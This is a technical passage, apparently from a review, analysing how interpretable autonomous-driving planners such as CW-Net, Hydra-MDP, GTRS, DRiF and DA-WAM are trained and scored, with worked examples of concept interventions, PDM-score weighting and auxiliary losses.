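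Echterhoff and colleagues call the concept model competitive. On Comma2k19 it had the lowest distance error of the Longformer models, but its steering error was more than ten times the error with the best unnamed features. Sentences about weather and traffic probably contain little information about how sharply a road bends. GapFormer did better than the concept model in all four columns of results. The results are also erratic. ResNet's distance error was under 4 m on one dataset and 26.5 m on the other, so any one comparison is weak evidence.

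The design is less of a bottleneck because the Longformer also receives the car's past speeds, steering angles and distances to the vehicle ahead. A recent distance predicts the next one well, and it reaches the output without passing through any concept. Setting every sentence about a vehicle ahead to zero would not remove that information.

The other problem is that 643 sentences may not restrict the information that reaches the decision. The CLIP features in the comparison contain 512 numbers per frame. Each similarity score is a weighted sum of the image encoder's numbers after they are scaled to unit length. If the concept model's encoder is the same size and the sentences are varied enough, one can recover the 512 scaled numbers from the 643 scores. The concept layer would then hold the same information as CLIP's hidden layer in different coordinates, including whatever CLIP has encoded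 about loading-bay signs. In that case, the large gap between the concept and CLIP rows must come from how easily the Longformer learned from each form. A named layer restricts a decision only if it discards information, which is a reason besides readability to prefer short vocabularies.

### When a concept can change the choice

When a planner chooses among candidate trajectories, some concepts, such as "slow", differ between candidates, while others describe the scene and may be the same for all of them. This distinction doesn't come up with X-rays.

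Take a toy planner with two concepts. Let $a$ be the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle", which is the same for every candidate, and $s$ the probability of "slow", which depends on the candidate. The planner gives each candidate the reward

$$R' = (1-s)(1-3a).$$

The first factor is larger for faster paths. The second is positive while $a$ is below one third, so the formula favours speed, and negative above that, so it penalises speed. With two candidates the rewards are:

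| Candidate | $a = 0.8$ | $a$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue ($s = 0.1$) | −1.26 | 0.9 |
| Brake ($s = 0.9$) | −0.14 | 0.1 |

At $a = 0.8$ the car brakes. After the intervention it continues, so the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" caused the braking. Reducing $a$ only to 0.4 would not have shown this, because the rewards are then −0.18 and −0.02 and the car still brakes. An intervention that leaves the choice unchanged is therefore poor evidence that a concept doesn't matter, unless the engineer has tried the full range of values.

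Now suppose the reward is a plain weighted sum, $R'_i = b + w_a a + w_s s_i$. The difference between two candidates is

$$R'_1 - R'_2 = w_s(s_1 - s_2).$$

The shared value $a$ has cancelled out because it changes both rewards equally, whatever its weight, so it can't affect which is higher. With $R' = 1 - s - 3a$, for example, the reward for continuing is 0.8 higher whether $a$ is 0.8 or 0. A display could show "approaching stopped vehicle: 80%", and that number would be inside the bottleneck and part of every score without affecting what the car does.

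Koh and colleagues could use a weighted sum to classify birds because each species has its own weights, so black wings can raise the score for a crow and lower it for a gull. A planner applies the same weights to every candidate path, so it needs either a reward in which concepts interact, like the product above, or concepts that vary with the path. Suppose the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.8 for continuing and 0.2 for braking. Under the additive reward $1 - s - 3a$, continuing then scores −1.5 and braking scores −0.5, so the car brakes. A screen that displayed only the values for the chosen path would show 20%, and a passenger might conclude that the stopped vehicle had little to do with the decision. To explain the braking, the screen would also need to show the 80% for continuing.

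### CW-Net

Kenny and colleagues call their method the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Like the prototype-wrapper network that preceded it, CW-Net keeps a trained network and replaces its final step. In the earlier method, a person selects example situations, called prototypes, and the network chooses an action according to how closely its current hidden values resemble those of the examples. This explains the action by comparison with a familiar case, but it doesn't identify which features of the example mattered, as a named concept can.

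The planner inside CW-Net scores 146 candidate trajectories. The researchers kept the weights of its encoder $E$ fixed and trained only the concept classifier $C$ and a new reward layer $R'$, which replaced the original $R$. Because the hidden values $\mathbf{z}_i$ depend on the candidate, the concept values $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i = C(\mathbf{z}_i)$ can differ between candidates, so the cancellation in the additive example need not occur.

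Training minimises the average of two losses. The concept loss compares $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i$ with the concept labels, and the trajectory loss is lower when the planner chooses the path closest to the human driver's. This is Koh and colleagues' joint training applied only to the last part of a network. The trajectory loss can therefore influence the concept values, which has the drawbacks for their meaning described above.

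The first version of the paper appeared in November 2024, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples, each labelled with several concepts.

Kenny and colleagues report that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of the original planner's. Two position errors in their supplementary results differ by slightly more, 1.1% and 1.3%, but the excess hardly matters in practice. Replacing the reward layer evidently had very little effect on these measures.

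The concepts were much less accurate than the driving. The 2024 version gives an accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23%, a recall of 77% and an F1 score of 0.31. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. Suppose the first three figures described a single yes-or-no concept. In 1,000 cases, the concept would apply about 164 times. The classifier would find 126 of these, miss 38, and wrongly report the concept in 422 other cases. A classifier that always answered "absent" would be right 84% of the time but would never find the concept. The 2024 figures don't support MIT News's claim that the large dataset made the concepts accurate in a wide range of settings.

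### Three tests on the road

In two of the three road tests, the ones with the traffic cone and the cyclist described earlier, the concept display gave the safety driver a reason to drop a plausible but mistaken theory about the car. In the third test, which concerned the concept "close to another vehicle", the team instead ran a separate concept classifier in parallel with the planner, and this classifier did not control the car. The display was therefore a side branch of the kind an auxiliary task provides. It may still have helped the driver, but it isn't evidence for making decisions pass through the concepts.

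The team then tested whether the explanations would change other people's minds. In a study with 120 participants, average agreement with the driver's mistaken belief was much lower with CW-Net's explanations (3.37) than without them (5.46). These ratings show that people believed the explanations, but they might also have believed a fluent, false one. A better measure is whether people can predict what the car will do next. MIT News reports that explanations significantly improved such predictions in larger online studies, which used situations recorded on Las Vegas roads.

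Kenny and colleagues excluded another situation from the study because no concept could explain why the car braked. The braking was caused by the component that generates the candidate trajectories. If every candidate slows down, the car slows down regardless of the concepts. In the cyclist test, the car braked because the rule-based safety system overrode the planner. The bottleneck covers only the choice between candidates, so an engineer investigating a stop has to first check that a faster candidate was available and that nothing overrode the choice.

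Tomov (2026), one of the study's senior authors, makes a stronger claim in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, published on the website of Motional, the company that built the car. He writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. His own description of the cyclist test, a few paragraphs later, is a counterexample.

### What "causally faithful" can mean

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful, unlike those from systems that generate a plausible account in ordinary language. MIT News quotes Kenny as saying that this provides certain guarantees. The scope of those guarantees matters a good deal, given a precision of 23%.

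$R'$ receives only the concept values, so any difference between two candidates' scores comes from a difference in those values. This is true by construction, and would be true even if the classifier were always wrong. It would also be true if someone shuffled the labels on the display, and the car would drive exactly as before, because its scores depend only on the values.

The label "approaching stopped vehicle" informs a driver only if the value under it is related to stopped vehicles. When that value rose beside the traffic cone, Kenny and colleagues concluded that the planner was responding as if a stopped vehicle were ahead, and Tomov writes of the planner "hallucinating" one. That explanation is reasonable, but a concept that gives three false alarms for every correct detection may be tracking something else, such as a particular kerb layout where the human drivers usually stopped.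 In that case, the planner would have learned to stop at such kerbs, and the label would describe its behaviour badly. The cone test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that the value rises and the car stops at that spot. An engineer could distinguish them by collecting other false alarms and looking for what the scenes have in common.

Kenny and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their concepts are poorly separated, and reply that poor separation is itself informative. This reply has some merit because the encoder is frozen, so the classifier can use only the values in $\mathbf{z}_i$, the same values that were available to the original reward layer. If no classifier can tell scenes with a cyclist from scenes without one using $\mathbf{z}_i$, the original planner could not have distinguished them either. A bad concept score then reveals a gap in the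 planner. The cyclist test supports this argument best. Tomov writes that the car as a whole detected the cyclist properly while the planner was not using that information. Copying a correct "cyclist: 99%" from the perception module would have been more accurate but would have hidden the problem.

However, the reply works only if the classifier can detect whatever information the encoder contains. A small classifier trained on few cyclists could miss some of it. In a side branch, that would only be a display error, but in CW-Net it would affect the driving, because the new reward layer can't respond to a cyclist that the concept classifier has missed. The wrapper might therefore have caused the planner's failure to respond to the cyclist. Running the original reward layer $R$ on the same recording would help show whether it did. If the old planner also chose paths through the cyclist, the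 fault probably predates CW-Net.

It is also odd that a planner using only the concept values drives within 1% of the original when those values are so often wrong about their concepts. Perhaps the planner relies mostly on a few well-predicted concepts, or the driving measures are too coarse to reveal the damage. The exact numerical values may also leak to $R'$ most of the information that $R$ used to receive. Koh and colleagues' warning about interventions applies here too. Setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero in CW-Net reliably shows how the planner depends on that number, but it is a much weaker test of how the planner depends on stopped vehicles.

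### What freezing the encoder leaves unchanged

Freezing the encoder was practical because it lets a company add CW-Net to a planner it already has and train only two comparatively small parts. However, it also prevents the concept labels from influencing the earlier layers. The encoder's hidden values keep the arrangement produced by imitation learning, and the classifier can identify the named concepts only as well as that arrangement allows.

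The classifier cannot recover information the encoder has discarded, however much labelled data it is trained on. Koh and colleagues started with networks pretrained on other images and continued training them on the concept labels, so the earlier layers could develop a bone spur detector if they lacked one. Doing the same in a planner might have raised CW-Net's concept accuracy, but it would also have produced a different planner, whose concept scores would no longer reveal gaps in the original one. Keeping the encoder frozen is therefore more useful for diagnosing a planner that is already on the road. A developer who wants to build a planner that represents cyclists properly has to let training on the labels change the encoder.

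### Showing what a concept responds to

Neither choice would let an engineer see what in the scene raised the value beside the traffic cone. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) try to make this visible by putting prototypes back into the model, this time to determine the concepts. Their network cuts an image into parts and matches each part to the most similar of a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype is a small picture with a list of concepts attached, and the network assigns those concepts to the matching image part. The model then makes its decision from the hard concept values alone. An engineer can inspect what a concept means by looking at its pictures, since "red" applies to an image if some part of it looks like one of the pictures listed under "red".

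A person can look through the pictures and correct the wrong ones. If the prototypes for "stopped vehicle" included a loading-bay sign, an engineer could delete or relabel it, which would repair the concept for every future scene rather than change a single prediction, as an ordinary intervention does. Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of other recent concept bottleneck models. But the method works on parts of still images, and a photograph of a stopped car looks much like one of a car moving at the same speed as the camera. Many driving concepts concern motion or the relation between a path and an obstacle, so a planner would need prototypes that combine short video clips with a candidate trajectory, and these would be considerably harder for a person to check at a glance.

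## Training separate scores for safety, rules, progress and comfort

A network can learn to score candidate trajectories on an objective, such as avoiding collisions, only if every candidate has a label. Recordings of human driving can't provide all these labels, because the driver took only one path.

### A learned cost for each place and time

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes an early planner that learned from comparisons instead of the missing labels. Its network turns laser scans and a map into a cost for every position around the car at several future moments. The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its positions at those moments, $C(\tau) = \sum_t c_t(\tau(t))$. The planner samples many drivable paths and picks the one with the lowest cost.

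Nobody knows the correct cost of being at a certain spot two seconds from now. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared the human's path $\tau^{*}$ with sampled paths $\tau_i$. In outline, their loss is

$$\max_i \big[\, C(\tau^{*}) - C(\tau_i) + m_i \,\big]_+ ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The margin $m_i$ is larger for paths that lie further from the human's or break a traffic rule. The loss reaches zero once the human's path is cheaper than every sampled path by at least the margin.

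An engineer can display these costs as a map, which might show high values over a stationary vehicle and low ones in the free lane beside it. But the map has only one number for each place and time, so a high cost near the lane marking could reflect a risk of collision, a solid line, or how rarely human drivers went there. Separating these reasons requires a label for each objective. Later planners were trained on labels from a benchmark's scoring rule.

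### The PDM score

The benchmark is NAVSIM, and its rule is called the PDM score after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same rule to choose among its own proposals. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the planner under test receives sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along that path, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The outcome determines five subscores between 0 and 1:

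| Subscore | How the rule computes it |
|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
| Drivable-area compliance (DAC) | 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| Ego progress (EP) | distance along the route, divided by an estimate of the furthest the car could safely get |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car is ever about to hit something at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
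| Comfort (C) | compares acceleration, and how abruptly it changes, with fixed limits |

The PDM score combines them as

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a path that hits a pedestrian scores 0 however much progress it makes.

A car could pass the stationary vehicle in two ways that both avoid a collision, stay on the road and are comfortable. If it drives straight at the vehicle and changes lane at the last moment, it might have a progress of 0.9 but a TTC of 0, which gives $(4.5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.54$. If it slows down before changing lane, it might have a progress of 0.6 and a TTC of 1, which gives $(3 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.83$.

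Some of the trade-offs in the weights are questionable. A path with full progress and a TTC subscore of 0 scores 7/12, the same as standing still for four seconds. *NAVSIM* defends the weights by noting that the top three entries in its 2024 competition keep their ranks when all subscores count equally. This suggests that the ranking of whole systems doesn't depend heavily on the weights, but it doesn't show that the weighted score is higher for the better of two paths in a particular scene.

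### Hydra-MDP step by step

The PDM rule requires the true positions of all road users over the next four seconds, which a car doesn't have while driving. In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network to predict the subscores from sensor data. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Here, the two teachers are the rule-based simulation and the human recordings.

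Li and colleagues first built a fixed set of candidate trajectories, which they call a planning vocabulary. They randomly sampled 700,000 four-second trajectories from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, grouped similar ones into 4,096 or 8,192 clusters, and used the centre of each cluster as a candidate. They use the same candidates for every scene, so many of them leave the road when the street is narrow.

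They then simulated every candidate in every training scene and stored its subscores. NAVSIM has about 103,000 training samples, so the larger vocabulary requires roughly 840 million simulated paths. The network can then learn from thousands of labelled paths per scene, including crashes that no human driver would demonstrate.

The network encodes camera images and laser scans into a description of the scene. It also turns each candidate into a vector. Attention layers then add information about the other candidates and the scene, producing a hidden vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ for candidate $i$. Small output networks, called scoring heads, each predict one subscore from $\mathbf{v}_i$. Another head predicts how closely the candidate resembles the human's path.

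The imitation head learns a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Its target for candidate $T_i$ depends on the distance to the human path $\hat{T}$:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{-(\hat{T} - T_i)^2}}{\sum_j e^{-(\hat{T} - T_j)^2}}.$$

Each of the other heads learns to match its simulated subscore $\hat{S}_i^m$ through a binary cross-entropy loss, which is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{kd} = -\sum_{m,i} \Big[ \hat{S}_i^m \log S_i^m + (1 - \hat{S}_i^m) \log (1 - S_i^m) \Big].$$

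When the car drives, the planner picks the candidate with the lowest cost

$$-\Big( w_1 \log S_i^{im} + w_2 \log S_i^{NC} + w_3 \log S_i^{DAC} + w_4 \log \big(5 S_i^{TTC} + 2 S_i^{C} + 5 S_i^{EP}\big) \Big).$$

With $w_1 = 0$ and the other weights at 1, this ranks candidates by the PDM score computed from their predicted subscores. Li and colleagues instead tried many combinations of weights and kept the best. The imitation weight $w_1$ was typically between 0.01 and 0.1, $w_2$ and $w_3$ between 0.1 and 1, and $w_4$ between 1 and 10.

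These weights can weaken the effect of a predicted collision. A predicted NC of 0.01 would multiply the PDM score by 0.01, but with $w_2 = 0.1$ the corresponding factor is $0.01^{0.1} = 0.63$. The imitation score can also matter more than its small weight suggests. Suppose the imitation head matches its target exactly and the squared distances of two candidates from the human's path differ by 100. Their log scores then also differ by 100, and with a weight of 0.05 their costs differ by 5. A drop in NC from 0.99 to 0.01 adds at most 4.6 to the cost, so resemblance to human driving could outweigh a predicted crash. An engineer can detect this because each term of the cost is available separately. If the car brakes beside a loading-bay sign, for example, the engineer can check whether the collision score or the imitation score was responsible.

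### One score or several

Li and colleagues compared versions of their planner on NAVSIM. All values are out of 100. The imitation-only version is VADv2, an earlier planner that they retrained.

| Version with 8,192 candidates | DAC | EP | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 89.1 | 76.0 | 80.9 |
| Learns the overall PDM score | 88.9 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| Learns separate subscores | 91.7 | 77.6 | 83.0 |
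| Separate subscores, tuned weights | 96.1 | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| The same, with progress labels added | 96.0 | 78.7 | 86.5 |

Learning the overall score as a single number worked slightly worse than imitation alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to the PDM score's irregular distribution, which is plausible because one failure reduces the score to zero. Separate predictions also allow their weights to be tuned, which added another 2.7 points.

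Small differences in this table may be due to chance. *NAVSIM* reports three training runs of one planner, TransFuser, that differed only in their random seed and scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. Given that spread, the 0.8-point gain from the progress labels is uncertain, while the 2.8-point difference between training one score and several is probably real. The overall score is computed for each scene and then averaged, so *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averaged subscores into the formula. For the last row, doing so would give 83.9 instead of 86.5.

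Larger image encoders raised the PDM score to about 90, and a combination of three models reached 91.0 and won the 2024 competition. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 89.1 even though it received the true positions of all objects. A student can beat PDM-Closed because its labels are computed by applying the scoring rule to the recorded future, whereas PDM-Closed has to predict the future.

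### GTRS and iPad

A fixed vocabulary of paths may not contain the right one for an unusual scene. GTRS, the planner in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025), extends Hydra-MDP with a diffusion model that generates extra candidate paths for the current scene by refining random noise. It also trains the scorer on a very dense vocabulary, randomly leaving out candidates so that the scorer can handle sets of paths it wasn't trained on. Training on altered sensor images makes it less sensitive to unfamiliar views.

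GTRS competed on the second version of NAVSIM, which uses an extended score, EPDMS. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TL} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{C} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}.$$

The new terms are driving in the correct direction (DDC), obeying traffic lights (TL), keeping to the lane (LK) and extended comfort (EC), which compares consecutive plans. GTRS has a separate head for each subscore.

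An ensemble of six GTRS variants won the competition with an EPDMS of 49.4 out of 100, close to PDM-Closed's score. The score is low because this version of NAVSIM includes harder scenes. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), the car starts these scenes from a shifted or rotated position, and the planner has to work from synthetic images. The result isn't comparable with EPDMS values above 80 on ordinary recordings.

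*iPad* (2025) starts from a small set of learned proposals instead of a vocabulary. It refines them over several rounds, each time collecting scene information from the area around the proposed path. Two auxiliary tasks, mapping and collision prediction, help train the planner. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) note in *Driving the Wrong Way* that iPad concentrates on the overall PDM score, while GTRS predicts each subscore.

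iPad reaches a PDM score of 91.7, so learning an overall score evidently doesn't prevent a planner from doing well. Li and colleagues' poor result with a single score may have depended on their fixed vocabulary or other details of their training. The better reason for separate heads is diagnosis. If a planner rejects a lane change with an overall score of 0, the engineer doesn't know whether it expected a collision or expected to leave the road.

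### What the labels constrain

The labels determine what the heads should output. They affect the shared hidden vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ only indirectly, through gradients, the signals that tell training how to change each value. If a head consists of a single linear layer with weights $\mathbf{u}_m$ followed by a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the gradient of the distillation loss is

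$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{kd}}{\partial \mathbf{v}_i} = \sum_m \big(S_i^m - \hat{S}_i^m\big)\, \mathbf{u}_m .$$

Each head therefore moves the hidden vector along its own direction, in proportion to its error. After training on many scenes, $\mathbf{v}_i$ holds enough information to tell colliding paths from safe ones, but none of its individual values has a fixed meaning. As with an unconstrained layer, an invertible matrix could mix these values without changing any score.

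The labels also don't control which information a head uses. Motzkus and Bernhard found that a feature inside GTRS that responds to a car ahead also influences the traffic-light score, probably because cars often queue at red lights. If the traffic-light head relies on the car ahead instead of the light, it can be right at most junctions but wrong at a red light with no queue.

The scores in Hydra-MDP still work much like the values in a concept bottleneck. The planner chooses a path using only the named scores and the imitation score, so an engineer can overwrite one path's collision score and see whether the choice changes. However, the layers below the heads that produce these scores are as opaque as those in any other network.

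### Full marks with no traffic light in sight

A traffic-light head predicts the absence of a violation, as do the heads for collisions and the drivable area. It gives its maximum score when the light is green, but Motzkus and Bernhard point out that it also does so when the scene contains no traffic light. A high score can therefore mean that the network found a green light, that there was no light, or that the network missed a red one.

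This makes the heads harder to study. Common interpretability methods look for the inputs that activate an output most strongly. For a compliance head, those are mostly scenes in which nothing relevant happens, while the informative scenes get the lowest scores. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future models predict violations directly and invert the result afterwards, so that a high value corresponds to something visible, such as a red light on the car's path.

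They don't test the idea, and it would change less than it seems to for the heads described here. A sigmoid satisfies $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, so a network trained on inverted labels can reach the same loss with the same hidden layers by reversing the signs in its last layer. Attribution methods would have a better starting point, but training would do no more to make the network detect the light. Restricting the head to adding up evidence for a violation, for instance by requiring non-negative weights, would be a bigger change.

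Inverting the score still leaves the ambiguity, because a violation score of 0 can mean either that the road has no traffic lights or that the network missed a red one. Separating these cases requires an additional label for whether a relevant light is present. This label is awkward to obtain in NAVSIM. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that NAVSIM's maps record the state of traffic lights and signs but not their precise positions, so the researchers had to construct approximate positions.

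Average compliance scores are also poor evidence that a planner handles lights well. On the second version of NAVSIM, a network that receives only the car's own motion and its navigation command, with no camera images, scores 99.6 out of 100 for traffic-light compliance. Violations are evidently so rare in this test that ignoring the lights barely lowers the score.

### Ranking risks instead of measuring them

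PDM subscores are easy to label because they mostly reduce to yes-or-no questions. A graded quantity such as risk is harder to label because no instrument measures how dangerous a spot on the road is. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a map of the car's surroundings, like the Neural Motion Planner's, but adds labels that record only which of two places is riskier.

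For each training frame, they sample 300 locations, half of them near likely conflicts and the rest at random on lanes the car can reach. A rule sorts risky locations into three classes. The most serious is overlap, where the car and another road user would be in the same place at the same time. Next comes a conflict between their paths at different times, and last a place that another road user will merely occupy. Within a class, the rule compares numerical risk scores and skips pairs that are nearly equal. The loss for a pair with predicted risks $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{r}_j$ is

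$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - y_{ij}(\hat{r}_i - \hat{r}_j)\big),$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if location $i$ is riskier and −1 if it is safer, and $\gamma$ is the required gap.

Tian and colleagues tested their model, DRiF, on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator. They also trained a version that predicts the rule's numerical risk scores directly:

| Model | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
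|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, a strong earlier planner | 85.65 | 69.09% |
| DRiF, numerical risk scores | 85.41 | 70.45% |
| DRiF, ranked pairs | 88.78 | 75.91% |

Numerical risk labels were hardly better than no risk labels, while ranking helped on both measures. Ranking beat numerical labels by 12 routes out of 220, so a second training run would be useful. When both models received four consecutive frames, DRiF had collisions on fewer routes than TransFuser++ (15.91% against 22.73%), but with a single frame it had collisions on more (25.45% against 20.45%). This may be because the risk depends on where other road users are heading, which one frame shows poorly.

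In another of the study's comparisons, removing the risk labels from DRiF lowers its driving score by 26 points to 62.40, far below that of TransFuser++, which never had risk labels. Something else in the training procedure must depend on the risk task, so the drop greatly overstates the value of the labels.

Ranking also limits how an engineer can use the map. The loss compares locations only within a frame, so adding the same amount to every value in that frame doesn't change the loss. A risk of 0.7 in one scene isn't necessarily worse than 0.4 in another, and an engineer can't set a fixed level at which the car should brake. The risk task is auxiliary because the planner computes its path from the hidden layer that the task helped to shape, rather than from the map.

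### Predicted futures trained on driving outcomes

Driving labels can also shape a network's predictions of the future. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop after a given action, often as hidden values instead of images. Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in a simulated task where a robot pushes an object. For one world model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.90 across all candidate actions but only 0.11 among the four with the best predicted scores, where the ranking matters.

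*DA-WAM* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the predicted futures on driving outcomes as well as on video. Its planner generates 32 candidate paths and computes a separate set of hidden vectors for each, intended to represent the future if the car takes that path. A scorer combines these vectors with the path and the current scene, then outputs the five PDM subscores and an overall utility.

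The recording shows what happened half a second later only for the path the human drove, so the loss for predicting the future applies only to the candidate closest to that path. Only the subscore and utility labels directly train the other 31 sets of vectors, so those vectors will hold whatever helps predict collisions or progress, which may not be much like a future scene.

A further stage of training concentrates on safety. The labelled examples include paths that lie close to the human's but lead to a collision or a near miss, and an extra loss requires the best safe candidate to outscore the highly ranked unsafe ones by a margin. Zhong and colleagues report these results, again out of 100:

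| Version | NC | TTC | EP | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predicted future | 98.45 | 95.48 | 91.36 | 93.31 |
| One future shared by all candidates | 99.02 | 96.54 | 88.68 | 92.81 |
| A future for each candidate | 98.88 | 96.33 | 90.47 | 93.46 |
| The same after safety training | 99.11 | 96.81 | 89.97 | 93.68 |

Predicting a separate future for each candidate adds just 0.15 points over predicting none, well within the spread that *NAVSIM* found between random seeds of TransFuser. More clearly, both the predicted futures and the safety training improved the collision measures but somewhat reduced progress. In a separate comparison, small trainable additions that let the image encoder adapt to driving made a bigger difference, raising the score from 91.95 to 92.98, which supports training the earlier layers instead of freezing them.

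On the first version of NAVSIM, DA-WAM ranks its candidate paths by utility alone. The scorer computes the utility alongside the subscores rather than from them, so overwriting a collision score would not change the ranking. DA-WAM could therefore choose a path with a high utility even if its collision score indicated a likely crash. Predicting the subscores is an auxiliary task in DA-WAM, whereas in Hydra-MDP the heads that predict the same quantities determine the choice of path.

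### Errors inherited from the rule

A head trained on simulated labels learns to predict the output of the rule that generated them. Where the rule is wrong, a perfectly trained head is wrong too, and more data won't correct the error.

Some errors come from what the rule leaves out. The original PDM score ignores traffic lights and stop signs, so a planner loses no points for running a red light if no collision follows. Li and colleagues also had to drop the term for driving in the correct direction because of an implementation problem, so their planner has no head for it. The imitation score can partly compensate for such gaps, since human drivers usually stop at red lights.

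Under the rule, the car is also not at fault when another vehicle hits it from behind. In the scene with the stationary vehicle, a lane change in front of a faster car could therefore receive the full score for collision avoidance. Training on these labels does little to teach planners to use a rear view. Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from iPad and saw no change in the features they extracted from its hidden layer. GTRS has no rear camera, and *TrajMoE* (2025) describes its input as three forward-facing images joined side by side.

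The other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car, so the simulation also penalises paths on which they would have given way in reality. The simulation stops after four seconds, so a crash in the fifth second counts only if the time-to-collision check detects it in advance.

*FlowR2A* (2026) explains that the NAVSIM benchmark uses the path from a planner called PDM-Closed only to normalise progress, so a mistake in that path can't directly cause a dangerous path to be labelled safe. It can still distort the comparison between paths. If PDM-Closed covers 20 m where 40 m would have been safe, a 20 m path and a 40 m path both get the full progress score. Li and colleagues caution that NAVSIM's version of PDM-Closed may contain errors, including inconsistent braking. Human drivers score only 87.5 out of 100 for progress, so a planner that learns to maximise this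 score will tend to drive further than people do in the same four seconds.

Benchmark results don't reveal these errors, because the same rule produces both the training labels and the final score. *Driving on Registers* reports a PDM score of 94.6 for a planner trained with extra simulated data, almost equal to the human drivers' 94.8. But the planner scored lower than the humans on collisions (99.1 against 100) and made up for it with progress (91.6). Few people would consider the two records equally good, even though the human scores are somewhat inflated because the benchmark excludes scenes in which the humans scored below 80.

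*NAVSIM* checked the PDM score against closed-loop simulation and found that it predicts closed-loop results better than distance from the human's path does. But the learned planners in that check had imitated human drivers, and a planner trained on the score has more opportunity to exploit its gaps. DA-WAM scores 93.7 on NAVSIM but completed only 24.66% of its closed-loop routes on Bench2Drive. Those routes are simulated and deliberately difficult, so errors in the score can't account for the whole difference, but a developer who had only the PDM score would have had no warning of the low completion rate.

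## Shaping hidden layers with additional prediction tasks

DA-WAM learns to predict collision scores but does not use them to choose its final path on NAVSIM. Learning to predict them still affects how it drives, because the training changes hidden layers that the planner uses. Many planners are trained with auxiliary tasks of this kind, ranging from predicting the edge of the road to generating a written explanation of the manoeuvre.

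### How an additional loss changes a layer

Suppose the planner shares a hidden layer $\mathbf{h}$ with an auxiliary head that detects stationary vehicles. The training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, so the gradient that reaches the shared layer is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{h}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}}{\partial \mathbf{h}} + \lambda \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}}{\partial \mathbf{h}}.$$

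Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce this sum. If the head misses a stationary vehicle, the second term pushes $\mathbf{h}$ towards values from which the head would have detected it. Over many scenes, the encoder learns to produce a layer with enough information for both predictions.

Engineers can also block the second term before it reaches the encoder. The head then learns what it can from a layer trained only for driving, and the car drives exactly as it would without the head.

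### The loss in Drive-JEPA

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-JEPA*, describe a planner whose loss has four parts. The planner generates 32 candidate paths with eight future positions each, and it keeps a hidden vector for every position. Over several rounds, it moves the positions and updates the vectors with image information from around them. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}} + 1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} + 1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{colli}}.$$

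| Term | Label | What the hidden vectors need to contain |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}$ | the human's path and a few others that score well in simulation | enough to place a candidate near each of these paths |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}$ | the simulated EPDMS of each candidate | how good the path is as a whole |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$ | whether each position is on the road and on the route | the layout of the road around that position |
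| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{colli}}$ | whether the car would collide at each position in a replay of the recording | where other road users will be at that moment |

The map task provides two yes-or-no labels for each of 256 positions, or 512 labels per scene in every round. A recording contains only one human path, so these labels give the encoder far more to learn from than the path alone. Wang and colleagues chose them because training on them takes less computation than training on a full map or a list of every object in the scene.

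Each task's influence on the shared layers depends on the size of its weighted gradient there, so the weight of 2 doesn't mean that the road matters twice as much as collisions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}$ is a distance, while the map loss is computed from probabilities. Switching the distances from metres to centimetres would make $\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}$ 100 times larger, and the same weights would leave the other tasks with almost no influence.

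To choose a path, the planner combines the overall score $S$ of each candidate with a comfort score $S_c$, which measures how well the candidate agrees with the previously chosen path:

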